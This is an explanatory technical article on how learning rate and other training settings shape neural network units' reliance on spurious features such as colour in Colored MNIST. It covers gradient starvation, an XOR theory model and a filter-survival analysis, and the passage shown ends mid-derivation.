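# How learning rate and other training settings affect neural network units' reliance on spurious features

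## Spurious features, network units and the size of a training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match the labels of a set of examples. The network often uses a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the network is later used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a network that has learned to associate camels with deserts and so mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. How much a network relies on such a feature depends partly on the data. It also seems to depend on the training settings, above all the learning rate, which scales every change to the weights.

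### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, made the coloured version used as the running example here. The label is the digit, 0 to 9, and each digit is assigned its own colour, which most of its images have. Barsbey and colleagues train on 60,000 such images, and the colour matches the digit in 97.5% of them. If zeros are assigned red, for example, nearly all zeros are red and few other digits are.

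Digit shape is the core feature because it predicts the label in both training and test data. Colour is the spurious feature. Formally, Barsbey and colleagues split each input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label differs. Each image also has a bias label, which is the digit its colour is associated with. (This "bias" is unrelated to the additive constant of the same name in many network layers.) A red zero is bias-aligned because its bias label, 0, matches its true label, while a red seven is bias-conflicting because its bias label is also 0. The share of bias-conflicting examples, ρ, is 0.025 here, or 1,500 of the 60,000 images.

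A classifier that looked only at colour would get 97.5% of the training images right without telling one shape from another. It would do equally well on test images with the same mixture of colours, and that is why average accuracy hides the problem. Nam and colleagues therefore test on a set with equally many images for every pair of digit and colour. In such a set colour carries no information about the digit, and going by colour alone would yield 10%. Accuracy on it is the unbiased test accuracy. They trained ordinary networks on several versions of the data:

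| Bias-conflicting share of training data (ρ) | Unbiased test accuracy | Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.63% | 75.17% |
| 2% | 62.29% | 58.13% |
| 1% | 50.34% | 44.83% |
| 0.5% | 35.34% | 28.15% |

Training on data without the colour correlation gave 96.41%. The two figures in the 2% row imply that the network got nearly all bias-aligned test images right. On a test set with the training mixture of colours, its accuracy would therefore have been about 99%, and that average would have concealed its lower accuracy on the remaining images.

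Worst-group accuracy is the other common measure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sort examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest group accuracy. Colored MNIST would have a hundred groups. Their Waterbirds data has four, made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

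Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

### From a unit to the loss

A unit is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. In the most common design, it then outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. This output is σ(w·x), where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and σ(a) = max(0, a) is a function called ReLU. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives all of the layer's inputs. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image in turn.

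A unit's weights determine what it responds to. A unit in the first layer receives the red, green and blue values of every pixel. If its weights are positive on red and negative on green and blue, it responds to red digits of any shape. If its weights are the same for all three colours, positive along a vertical stroke down the middle and negative on either side, it responds to the digit 1 in any colour. A unit can also respond partly to colour and partly to shape. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) split each unit's weights in a small theoretical network into components, including one along the core feature and one along the spurious feature, and track the length of each through training.

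The last layer combines the outputs of the final units into ten scores, one per digit. These scores are the logits, z₀ to z₉. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The cross-entropy loss on an image whose true label is y is then

ℓ = −log π_y

A network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on every image. The loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, and 4.61 when it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01.

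This loss falls at the rate 1 − π_y as the logit of the true label rises. The rate is 0.01 for an image with π_y = 0.99 and 0.99 for a confidently misclassified image with π_y = 0.01. An image's loss affects the weights only through the logits, so an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently has almost no effect on any unit.

### One step of gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in many small steps. At each step it picks a random batch of B training images and computes the gradient of their average loss, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew. It then moves every weight the opposite way:

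w_(t+1) = w_t − η g_t, where g_t = (1/B) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i

Here w_t is all the weights after t steps, ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on image i of the batch, and η is the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues use batches of 100 on Colored MNIST, which contain two or three bias-conflicting images on average. About one batch in thirteen contains none.

The learning rate η is different from the update size, which is the length of the change in the weights, w_(t+1) − w_t. Under plain SGD, the update size is η times the length of the gradient, which varies greatly during training. At η = 0.1, a gradient of length 5 moves the weights by 0.5, and a gradient of length 0.01 moves them by 0.001. A batch with several confidently misclassified images can therefore cause a large update even if the learning rate stays the same.

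Batch size, momentum and the choice of optimizer also affect the update. A larger batch averages over more images, so the gradient varies less between steps and any one unusual image has less effect. Momentum adds a fixed fraction of the previous update to each new one, so gradients that keep pointing the same way accumulate. With a fraction of 0.9, the update can grow to ten times its size without momentum. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent magnitude, so the size of its updates depends mostly on η and little on the overall scale of the gradients.

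### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the training data, shape always predicts the label correctly and colour is wrong for one image in forty, yet networks learn colour first. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on bias-aligned images quickly dropped towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only when the other loss was nearly zero. A colour rule would produce this pattern, because as a network becomes more confident that red means zero, its loss on red sevens rises. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) likewise found that colour almost exclusively determined the output of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, up to its second pass through Colored MNIST.

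The correlation alone does not explain this. When Nam and colleagues swapped the roles, making colour the label and digit shape the spurious feature, unbiased accuracy was 99.97%, almost the same as the 100% reached after training on unbiased data. They concluded that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines an "easier", or simpler, feature as one for which a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to learn the simpler predictive features first, or to learn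 only those.

They found the second, stronger possibility. One of their datasets has fifty input coordinates, one simple and 49 with five bands, and each predicts the label perfectly by itself. The trained networks used only the simple coordinate. Shuffling it among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the result. In an image version, each input was an MNIST digit (zero or one) stacked on a photograph (a car or a truck). Four standard image networks classified by the digit and ignored the photograph, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

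Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the other features never catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, developed the idea into a theory. The mechanism follows from the slope of the cross-entropy loss. Once colour is enough to classify an image confidently, 1 − π_y is close to zero for that image, so the image contributes almost no gradient to the units that might have learned its shape. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every position in the book right by learning to read the arrows, which leaves no error from which it could learn chess.

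Their definition puts this in terms of strengths. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data, and z_j* the network's response to another feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

that is, if strengthening i in the data leaves the network with a weaker response to j. They proved that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one, under simplifying assumptions: two classes, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar have since removed the linear approximation for a two-layer ReLU network with ordinary SGD. In their model the spurious feature grows first, exponentially fast, and suppresses the core feature. Their full theorem, however, requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. For a constant share, which is the situation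 in Colored MNIST, they offer preliminary evidence that the network does learn the core feature in the end, without forgetting the spurious one.

### Keeping the shortcut or dropping it

Starvation cannot be complete in Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the wrong label on 1,500 training images and the loss on them stays high. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that such minority examples can lead a network to learn the core feature. As the shortcut saturates, the examples that agree with it contribute less and less to the gradient, so the minority's relative weight grows, enough in capable models to overcome simplicity bias.

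But a network can also remove the remaining loss by keeping the colour rule and memorising the exceptions. The Waterbirds networks seem to have done this, since they were perfect in training but poor on new waterbirds on land. Networks in another experiment by Shah and colleagues seem to have memorised exceptions too. In that experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every complex feature was always right. The networks reached 98% to nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, more than the simple feature alone allowed, but they stayed at about 95% on test data and made no use of the complex features.

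Whether a network memorises exceptions to the colour rule or learns digit shapes may depend on the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of the rule and whatever it fails to predict. On that view, a list of exceptions to the colour rule grows with every new batch of images, while digit shapes need to be described only once. Their theory predicts a switch from simple shortcuts to complex features once the training set is large enough, and the networks in their partly synthetic benchmark made that switch.

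Early attempts to reduce this reliance by changing training settings on a fixed dataset were discouraging. In the 95% experiment, Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and even the best networks ignored the complex features. They added that this did not prove such tuning could never remove the bias. On a small two-dimensional task, Pezeshki and colleagues found that training longer, using weight decay or switching the optimizer to Adam did not help either.

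Later results point the other way. Barsbey and colleagues report that higher learning rates raise unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST and several other datasets, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that whether SGD or Muon, a newer optimizer, works better depends on the strength of the spurious feature. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. In the two-dimensional task the easy feature fits every training example, and in the 95% experiment it is only weakly wrong, because the noisy points all lie close to the boundary. By contrast, the colour of a red seven points to zero as strongly as the colour of a real zero. A network that has learned colour may therefore keep relying on it and memorise the red sevens, or it may switch to shape. The question is how much the size of the training steps affects which of these happens.

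## How a unit comes to encode a spurious feature, and when its growth stops

An image network has too many interacting weights to describe one unit's training with exact equations. LaBonte and Muthukumar use a much simpler task, with one core feature, one spurious feature and otherwise only noise, so that they can calculate how fast each part of a unit's weights grows. They use these calculations to explain why units learn the spurious feature first, and to find a level of confidence beyond which training begins to shrink the part of the weights that encodes it.

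### A task with one shortcut

Each input x is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, so y = −x₁x₂. This rule, XOR ("exclusive or"), is the core feature and stands in for digit shape. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone, nor any weighted sum of them, predicts the label. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature and stands in for colour. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − ρ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, which are the bias-conflicting examples. The other d − 3 numbers are random.

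The network has one layer of p ReLU units, and its output is the average of their contributions:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

Here w_j is the list of unit j's input weights, and a_j is its output weight, whose sign determines whether the unit raises or lowers the output. A positive output stands for the label +1. The product γ = y f(x) is the margin on an example. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. With only two labels, the probability that the network gives to the true one is

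ψ(γ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

SGD trains the input and output weights together on the cross-entropy loss. The weights start out small. Each unit's input weight vector has length θ, for example 0.01, and its output weight is either θ or −θ. Every step uses a batch of new examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each unit's input weights into four parts. The spurious part, called s here, is the weight on x₃, and the orthogonal part is the weights on the random numbers. The weights on x₁ and x₂ make up the signal and opposing parts. The label is +1 exactly when (x₁, x₂) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so a unit with a positive output weight is useful if it responds to the difference x₁ − x₂. Its weights along that direction are its signal part, and its weights along the sum x₁ + x₂ are its opposing part, because a response to the sum would raise the output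 on examples labelled −1. For a unit with a negative output weight, the two directions swap roles. The smallest network that solves XOR optimally has four units, whereas any unit can pick up x₃ through a single weight.

### Why the spurious weight grows first

At the start of training the outputs are close to zero. The network gives every true label a probability of about ½, so all examples contribute equally to the gradient. Each unit is active on about half of them. The active bias-aligned examples push s towards the sign of the unit's output weight a, and the active bias-conflicting examples push it the other way. On average, one step changes s by

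Δs ≈ η a (½ − ρ)

The factor in brackets is 0.4 for ρ = 0.1 and 0.475 for ρ = 0.025. Because it is positive, s always moves towards the sign of a. In roughly half of the units, s starts with the opposite sign, shrinks to zero and then takes the sign of a. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this sign alignment takes on the order of √(log d / d)/η steps. For d = 100 and η = 0.05, that would be about four steps if the unspecified constant were one.

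From then on, a larger s makes the unit's response a better predictor of the label, which increases a, and a larger a increases the next change in s. The change in s per step is of order η(|s| + θ), so s grows exponentially.

The signal part gets a much weaker push at first. In a ReLU unit with a positive output weight, the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same label but push the unit's weight on the difference x₁ − x₂ in opposite directions. These pushes cancel if the unit is active equally often on both pairs, so a net push comes only from inputs where x₁ and x₂ determine whether the unit is active. Such inputs are rare early in training because the many random numbers outweigh x₁ and x₂. The initial push on the signal part is therefore smaller than the push on s by a factor of about √d, which is 10 for d = 100 and over 30 for d = 1,000.

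Both parts then grow exponentially, but the spurious part is far ahead. After on the order of (log log d)/η steps, the network's prediction equals x₃ on nearly every input. Up to this point, nothing has slowed the core feature's growth, and it lags only because it started further behind.

This part of the proof holds for any fixed ρ below one half. It also implies that the shortcut grows more slowly from the start when a larger share of the examples are bias-conflicting. At ρ = 0.25, the factor in brackets is 0.25, about half its value at ρ = 0.025.

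### The margin at which growth stops

As the network becomes confident, the examples no longer contribute equally. An example's weight in the gradient is proportional to 1 − ψ(γ), the probability that the network withholds from the true label. Once the network goes by x₃, all bias-aligned examples have roughly the same positive margin γ, and all bias-conflicting examples have roughly the margin −γ. An aligned example then pushes s up with strength 1 − ψ(γ), and a conflicting one pushes it down with strength ψ(γ). Weighted by their shares in the data, these give a net push of

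(1 − ρ)(1 − ψ(γ)) − ρ ψ(γ) = 1 − ρ − ψ(γ)

The output weight a has by now grown to almost the same size as s, so the spurious weight follows the recurrence

s_(t+1) − s_t ≈ η s_t (1 − ρ − ψ(γ_t))

where γ_t is the typical margin after t steps and grows roughly as s². For ρ = 0.1 the bracket is 0.4 at a margin of 0, 0.17 at a margin of 1 and 0.02 at a margin of 2. At a margin of 3 it is −0.05, and the weight shrinks. Growth stops where ψ(γ) = 1 − ρ, which means

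γ* = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

This balance margin is about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1 and 3.7 for ρ = 0.025. At γ*, the network predicts the bias label with probability 1 − ρ, which is the fraction of examples on which x₃ agrees with the true label. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the same expression as the output of the best possible classifier that can use only the spurious feature. For the ten digits of Colored MNIST with ρ = 0.025, the same reasoning again gives the bias label a probability of 0.975, and puts its logit about 5.9 above each of the others if the bias-conflicting images are spread evenly over the other nine digits.

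Under average gradients, a unit acquires a spurious weight much faster than it can lose one. The bracket in the recurrence can be as large as ½ − ρ while the network's predictions are uncertain, but it can never fall below −ρ, however overconfident they become. For ρ = 0.025, the fastest possible decline is therefore 19 times slower than the initial growth.

The core feature is already learned late, and the spurious weight slows it further in two ways. The first is gradient starvation: the network is already confident on most examples, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The second occurs within a single unit. When s is large, x₃ determines whether the unit is active, which leaves even fewer inputs on which x₁ and x₂ decide it, and only those inputs push the unit towards XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that both effects strengthen exponentially with s².

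### The main theorem and its conditions

Their main theorem covers the case where ρ is so small that the network never reaches the balance margin during the training period. For high-dimensional inputs, after on the order of log(d)/η steps, the network classifies almost all bias-aligned examples correctly and almost all bias-conflicting ones incorrectly. The same kind of network learns XOR in that many steps if x₃ is unrelated to the label, so just having a shortcut available is enough to prevent it from learning XOR in that time.

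All the conditions apply as d grows. The share ρ must shrink faster than 1/log d, and the learning rate faster than 1/log³ d. The initial weights must be small, the number of units must grow faster than log⁵ d, and each batch must consist of fresh examples and be much larger than d/θ². Colored MNIST does not fit this setting because its ρ is fixed at 0.025 and training reuses its 60,000 images many times.

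The simulation that illustrates the theorem does not strictly meet its conditions. It uses d = 100, ρ = 0.1, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01, ten units and batches of 5,000, whereas the conditions, read literally, would require more than 2,000 units and more than a million examples per batch. All the predicted phases still appeared. Some spurious weights first shrank to zero, then all the spurious weights grew exponentially and levelled off, while the signal parts stayed small. The phases therefore seem to occur under weaker conditions than the proof requires, although the simulations are illustrations without error bars.

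### An earlier result for nearly linear training

Yang and colleagues had proved a related result in 2024 under stronger simplifications. In their model every input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and noise. The network again has two layers, but it is very wide and minimises the squared difference between output and label. For such a network, earlier work had shown that the first part of training closely resembles the training of a linear model. During that period the network's response to each feature grows in proportion to ηt, and the two rates of growth have the ratio

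spurious : core = ‖v_s‖² (n_same − n_other) : ‖v_c‖² n_class

where n_class is the number of examples in a class, n_same is how many of them carry the spurious feature, and n_other is how many examples of the other class carry it. With two equal classes and ρ = 0.025, the ratio comes to 0.95 ‖v_s‖²/‖v_c‖². A spurious feature of the same length as the core feature would therefore grow slightly more slowly, and one twice as long would grow almost four times as fast. A strong correlation is not sufficient. The feature must also be prominent in the input.

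A second theorem bounds the core feature's contribution to the output once the linear model has finished learning, which takes a number of steps of order d log(d)/η. Let R be a feature's noise divided by its length, written R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature. With labels of ±1, the core feature contributes at most about √2 R_s/R_c to the output on a typical bias-aligned example. If R_s is a hundredth of R_c, this bound is about 0.014. This theorem, too, holds only if the share of bias-conflicting examples goes to zero as the dataset grows.

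The two theories define simplicity differently. In Yang and colleagues' theory, both features are directions in the input, and the network favours the less noisy one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, neither feature is noisy, and the network favours x₃ because a single weight can capture it, while no linear model can compute XOR. Colour in Colored MNIST is plausibly both less noisy than shape and simpler to compute. However, s stops growing after the early, nearly linear phase of training, and only LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory covers that later period.

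### Units that take up the core feature later

If ρ stays fixed, the network reaches the balance margin and LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof no longer applies, so they simulated training with larger values of ρ, again with d = 100, ten units and η = 0.05. The spurious weights grew exponentially and then shrank. Around step 500, several units began to learn the signal. By the end, the units with a large signal part were exactly those with a small spurious part, so the network had split into one subnetwork for each feature, as Qiu and colleagues had also observed. The signal subnetwork was larger for larger ρ. In runs with fifty units and a large enough ρ, the network eventually classified both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples perfectly, though it never fully lost the spurious feature.

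LaBonte and Muthukumar's intuitive explanation is that the margin overshoots γ*, the bracket in the recurrence turns negative, s shrinks, and the weaker suppression lets the signal grow. Their idealised calculation suggests a slightly different order. It replaces the network with one representative unit and lets the learning rate go to zero, so that training becomes a smooth curve. Here s rises to √γ* without overshooting and would stay there if nothing else changed. But the signal is still growing slowly, which makes the bias-aligned examples easier still and weakens their upward push on s. In this calculation, the core feature's growth therefore drives the spurious weight down, at least at first.

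The calculation also shows how long this takes. Let u be the length of the signal part, and measure time as τ = ηt, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At the balance margin, each bias-aligned example has weight ρ in the gradient and each bias-conflicting one has weight 1 − ρ. Both kinds push the signal up, since XOR is right for both. Their combined push is (1 − ρ)ρ + ρ(1 − ρ) = 2ρ(1 − ρ), and u grows exponentially at the rate

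R = 2ρ(1 − ρ) γ*

Starting from u₀, it reaches the size of the spurious weight at

τ* = ln(√γ* / u₀) / R

Take ρ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.01. The balance margin is 2.197 and its square root 1.48, so the signal has to grow by a factor of 148, whose logarithm is 5.0. The rate is 0.18 × 2.197 = 0.395. The crossing comes at τ* = 5.0/0.395, or about 12.6. At a learning rate of 0.05 that is about 250 steps, and at 0.005 about 2,500. Smaller shares of bias-conflicting examples delay it considerably:

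| Bias-conflicting share (ρ) | Balance margin (γ*) | Crossing time (ηt) | Steps at η = 0.05 | Steps at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.025 | 3.7 | 29.4 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 59.0 | 1,180 | 11,800 |

These values assume that s is already at its balance value. If s starts at s₀, the time it takes to reach that value adds roughly ln(√γ*/s₀)/(½ − ρ) to τ. With s₀ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the increase in τ is 12.5, or 250 steps at the higher rate. The formula also ignores the signal's effect on the margins, which matters only shortly before the crossing.

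The step counts are not predictions for any real network. Even in the ten-unit simulation with ρ = 0.1 that illustrates the main theorem, the signal stayed small throughout. The relationship between ρ and the delay is probably more reliable, because Qiu and colleagues find the same slowdown with a different method. They find that the spurious correlation multiplies the push towards the core feature by 4ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.36 for ρ = 0.1 and about 0.1 for ρ = 0.025. In their experiments with unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature completely when the spurious one was right 99% of the time.

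### What the learning rate can change

In the idealised calculation, the learning rate η appears only in the product ηt, where t is the number of training steps. If η is divided by ten, training takes ten times as many steps, but the units pick up the same features in the same order and reach the same weights. The growth rates in Yang and colleagues' theorem contain η in the same way.

A linear classifier behaves much like this. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solve its training exactly for inputs with very many dimensions, and find that it aligns first with a spurious direction and then with the core one. The first alignment takes a time of order 1/(η(v + Δ)) and the second a time of order 1/(ηΔ), where v measures how prominent the spurious feature is and Δ is the variance of the inputs around it. In their example v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the second alignment takes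 161 times as long as the first, whatever the learning rate. Their solution has a term in η² only in the equation for the overall length of the weights.

Two networks trained at different learning rates can therefore differ in their reliance on the spurious feature only because one learns more slowly. Suppose both train for 2,000 steps with ρ = 0.1, one at η = 0.05 and the other at η = 0.005. By the formula, the first has long passed the crossing and the second hasn't reached it, even counting from the balance margin. The second network would look more biased, but it would only need more time. A fair comparison has to train the slower network for longer, or at least until its training loss has stopped falling. If a gap remains after that, it must come from finite steps, noise, or a finite training set, which the idealisation leaves out.

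Finite steps make the smallest difference in this model. Near the balance margin, each step of the recurrence multiplies the distance of s from its balance value by 1 − ηR, so a step overshoots only if η exceeds 1/R. For ρ = 0.1, 1/R is about 2.5, fifty times the learning rate of the simulations, so ordinary steps on averaged gradients are much too small to overshoot. But this limit applies to a single averaged weight in a two-layer network. In a deep network, the loss curves far more sharply in some directions, and a moderate learning rate may be enough to overshoot along them.

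Noise comes from variation between batches. At the balance margin, a batch of B examples, k of them bias-conflicting, changes s by roughly ηs(ρ − k/B). With ρ = 0.025 and batches of 100, a batch with no bias-conflicting examples raises s by 0.025ηs, and a batch with five lowers it by the same amount. These fluctuations cancel on average, so noise can favour the core feature only indirectly. Two recent papers argue that it does. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* proves that, in linear models, SGD suppresses the spurious feature, more strongly with higher learning rates and smaller batches, while full-batch gradient descent does not. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which training examples compete to strengthen different subnetworks. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem cannot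 be used to test either claim, because it assumes a batch size that makes this noise negligible.

With a finite training set, the network can memorise the bias-conflicting examples, which are the only ones that push the spurious weight s down. If other units memorise them, the examples' margins become positive and their weight in the gradient disappears. The remaining net push on s is (1 − ρ)(1 − ψ(γ)), which is positive at every margin, so s keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and the balance at ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) no longer holds. Memorisation also weakens the push towards the core feature, because half of that push at the balance margin comes from the same few examples.

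Yang and colleagues expect this kind of memorisation when the bias-conflicting groups are small, and a baseline result they quote from an earlier benchmark is consistent with that. After ordinary training on a five-class version of Colored MNIST with ρ = 0.005, the network had 20.1% accuracy on average and 0% on its worst group. With five classes, a network that used only colour would score 20% on test images whose colour is unrelated to the digit, so this network had learned almost nothing about shape from the several hundred bias-conflicting images in every 100,000.

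## Whether class units and bias units keep their dominance during training

LaBonte and Muthukumar could follow a unit's reliance on the spurious feature because in their task one weight, s, determines it. A deep image network has no such weight, because each filter in its last layer receives the outputs of hundreds of earlier filters, each of which may respond to both colour and shape. Barsbey and colleagues therefore score each unit by comparing how much its output varies with the digit and with the colour. They tracked these scores in two networks during training. At the higher learning rate, units that responded mainly to the digit kept doing so, while units that responded mainly to the colour often did not.

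### Scoring a unit by digit and by colour

The class-selectivity index (CSI) compares a unit's response to one class with its response to the others. The first step is to average the unit's output over the images of each digit. Let M be the highest of the ten averages, M′ the mean of the other nine, and c the share of the top digit's images on which the unit is active, meaning that its output is above zero. Then

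CSI = c (M − M′) / (M + M′ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if the unit never fires. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all digits, and almost 1 for a unit that fires on every image of one digit and on nothing else. The bias-selectivity index (BSI) uses the same formula with bias labels in place of class labels, so for Colored MNIST it groups the images by colour. A unit is class-dominant if its CSI exceeds its BSI, and bias-dominant otherwise.

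Suppose a unit's mean output is 2.0 on zeros and 0.5 on the other digits, and it is active on 80% of the zeros. Its CSI is 0.8 × 1.5/2.5 = 0.48. Grouped by colour, the same outputs average 0.93 on red images and 0.62 on the rest, and the unit is active on 90% of the red images. Its BSI is 0.9 × 0.31/1.55 = 0.18. The unit is therefore class-dominant, although it also responds somewhat to red. (Both groupings have an overall mean of 0.65, as they must if they describe the same images.)

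Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used the index without the factor c. Barsbey and colleagues added it because many units in their networks are inactive on most images. A unit that fired on 2% of the zeros and on no other image would score almost 1 without c, but scores 0.02 with it.

A unit's CSI also depends on the images used to compute it. In the training images, 97.5% of zeros are red, so a unit that detected only red would look like a detector of zeros. If it output 1 on red images and 0 on all others, its CSI would be about 0.97. Barsbey and colleagues therefore compute the index on the unbiased test set, where the same unit has a CSI of 0.

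Even there, the index gives low scores to some useful units. A unit that responds equally to every digit except 1 carries information about shape, but its CSI is only about 0.06, so a slight preference for one colour would make it bias-dominant. A unit that never fires scores 0 on both indices, so it also counts as bias-dominant. The rule also doesn't take into account the size of the gap between the two scores, so a unit with scores of 0.11 and 0.10 counts the same as one with 0.48 and 0.18.

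A layer's average CSI seems to track how much the network uses the core feature. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on Double MNIST, in which each image contains two digits. The left digit is the core feature, which determines the label, and the brighter right digit is the spurious feature. Because the digits occupy different pixels, Integrated Gradients, a standard method, can estimate how much each contributes to the output. Across five architectures, the core digit's share of the contribution followed the same pattern as the average CSI when the learning rate changed. This supports using the average as a measure, but it doesn't test whether the rule sorts individual units correctly.

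### The survival test

Barsbey and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on Colored MNIST, one at a learning rate of η = 0.1 and the other at η = 0.001. At various steps they computed CSI − BSI for each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, using the filter's output averaged over all positions in the image. For each step, they calculated the survival of class-dominant and bias-dominant filters, which is the percentage of each type that were still of that type at the end of training.

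At η = 0.1, nearly all, and often all, of the filters that were class-dominant after about iteration 10 were also class-dominant at the end. Bias-dominant filters did not persist as reliably. By iteration 10, with batches of 100, the network has seen only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set, and has thousands of steps left.

Barsbey and colleagues do not describe the curves for the low learning rate (η = 0.001) in words, but the scales of their plots give some indication. The lowest label on the vertical axis is 0.6 for the low rate and 0.2 for the high one. Neither type's survival seems to have fallen far below 60% at the low rate, while survival fell to around 20% at the high rate for at least one type, presumably the bias-dominant filters.

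They ran the test to support an assumption in one of their proofs, that the part of the network computing the core feature has settled while the part computing the spurious feature is still changing. Qiu and colleagues assume instead that the spurious part is stable, so the two groups disagree about which units stay stable.

The test compares each filter's type at only two moments, so a filter that switched from shape to colour and back between them would count as a survivor. Both curves must also reach 100% at the last step, because every filter then has its final type by definition. High survival late in training is therefore not evidence of stability, and only the early part of the curves is informative.

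It is also not quite fair to compare the two learning rates at the same iteration. If progress depends on ηt, as in the idealised calculation, iteration 10 at η = 0.1 corresponds to iteration 1,000 at η = 0.001. After ten steps at the low rate, the network's weights are still close to their random starting values, and its filter types largely reflect those values.

### What chance alone would produce

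If most filters end up class-dominant, most of the early class-dominant filters will stay class-dominant even if a filter's early type has no influence on its final type. If the two types were independent and a share p of all filters ended up class-dominant, the share of filters that keep their type would be p for early class-dominant filters and 1 − p for early bias-dominant ones.

The final class-dominant share was probably 55.4% at the low learning rate (η = 0.001) and 85.9% at the high rate (η = 0.1). Barsbey and colleagues report "55.4% vs 85.9% for the two models respectively" after mentioning the high rate first, which literally means the reverse. However, their plots show the low rate first, and in their other ResNet18 runs on Colored MNIST the average CSI rose with the learning rate, within a range of 0.38 to 0.63.

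Simple accounting points the same way. Let q be the share of class-dominant filters at some earlier step, and let S_c and S_b be the survival of class-dominant and bias-dominant filters from that step. The final class-dominant filters consist of the surviving class-dominant ones and the converted bias-dominant ones, so

p = q S_c + (1 − q)(1 − S_b)

The low-rate plot has no label at 0.4, which suggests that S_b stayed above 0.4. With p = 0.859, the equation would then require q to be at least 0.65 at every plotted step, so nearly two thirds of the filters or more would have had to favour shape over colour from the start, when the weights were almost random. That seems unlikely for a task in which networks learn colour first. The 85.9% figure therefore more plausibly belongs to η = 0.1, although the axis labels do not prove this.

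On this reading, the survival rate expected by chance for class-dominant filters at the high learning rate is 85.9%, so the observed rate of nearly 100% is at most about 14 percentage points higher. Barsbey and colleagues argue that the final shares do not fully explain their result. Whether they are right depends on how many filters were class-dominant at the early steps, which they do not report. If there were 20, and each had an independent 85.9% chance of ending up class-dominant, all of them would survive about one time in 20. With 50 filters, all would survive about one time in 2,000. On the literal reading, the survival rate expected by chance is only 55.4%, so near-complete survival would be striking even for a few filters.

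The survival of bias-dominant filters adds less than it might seem to. If every class-dominant filter survives, the equation reduces to

S_b = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

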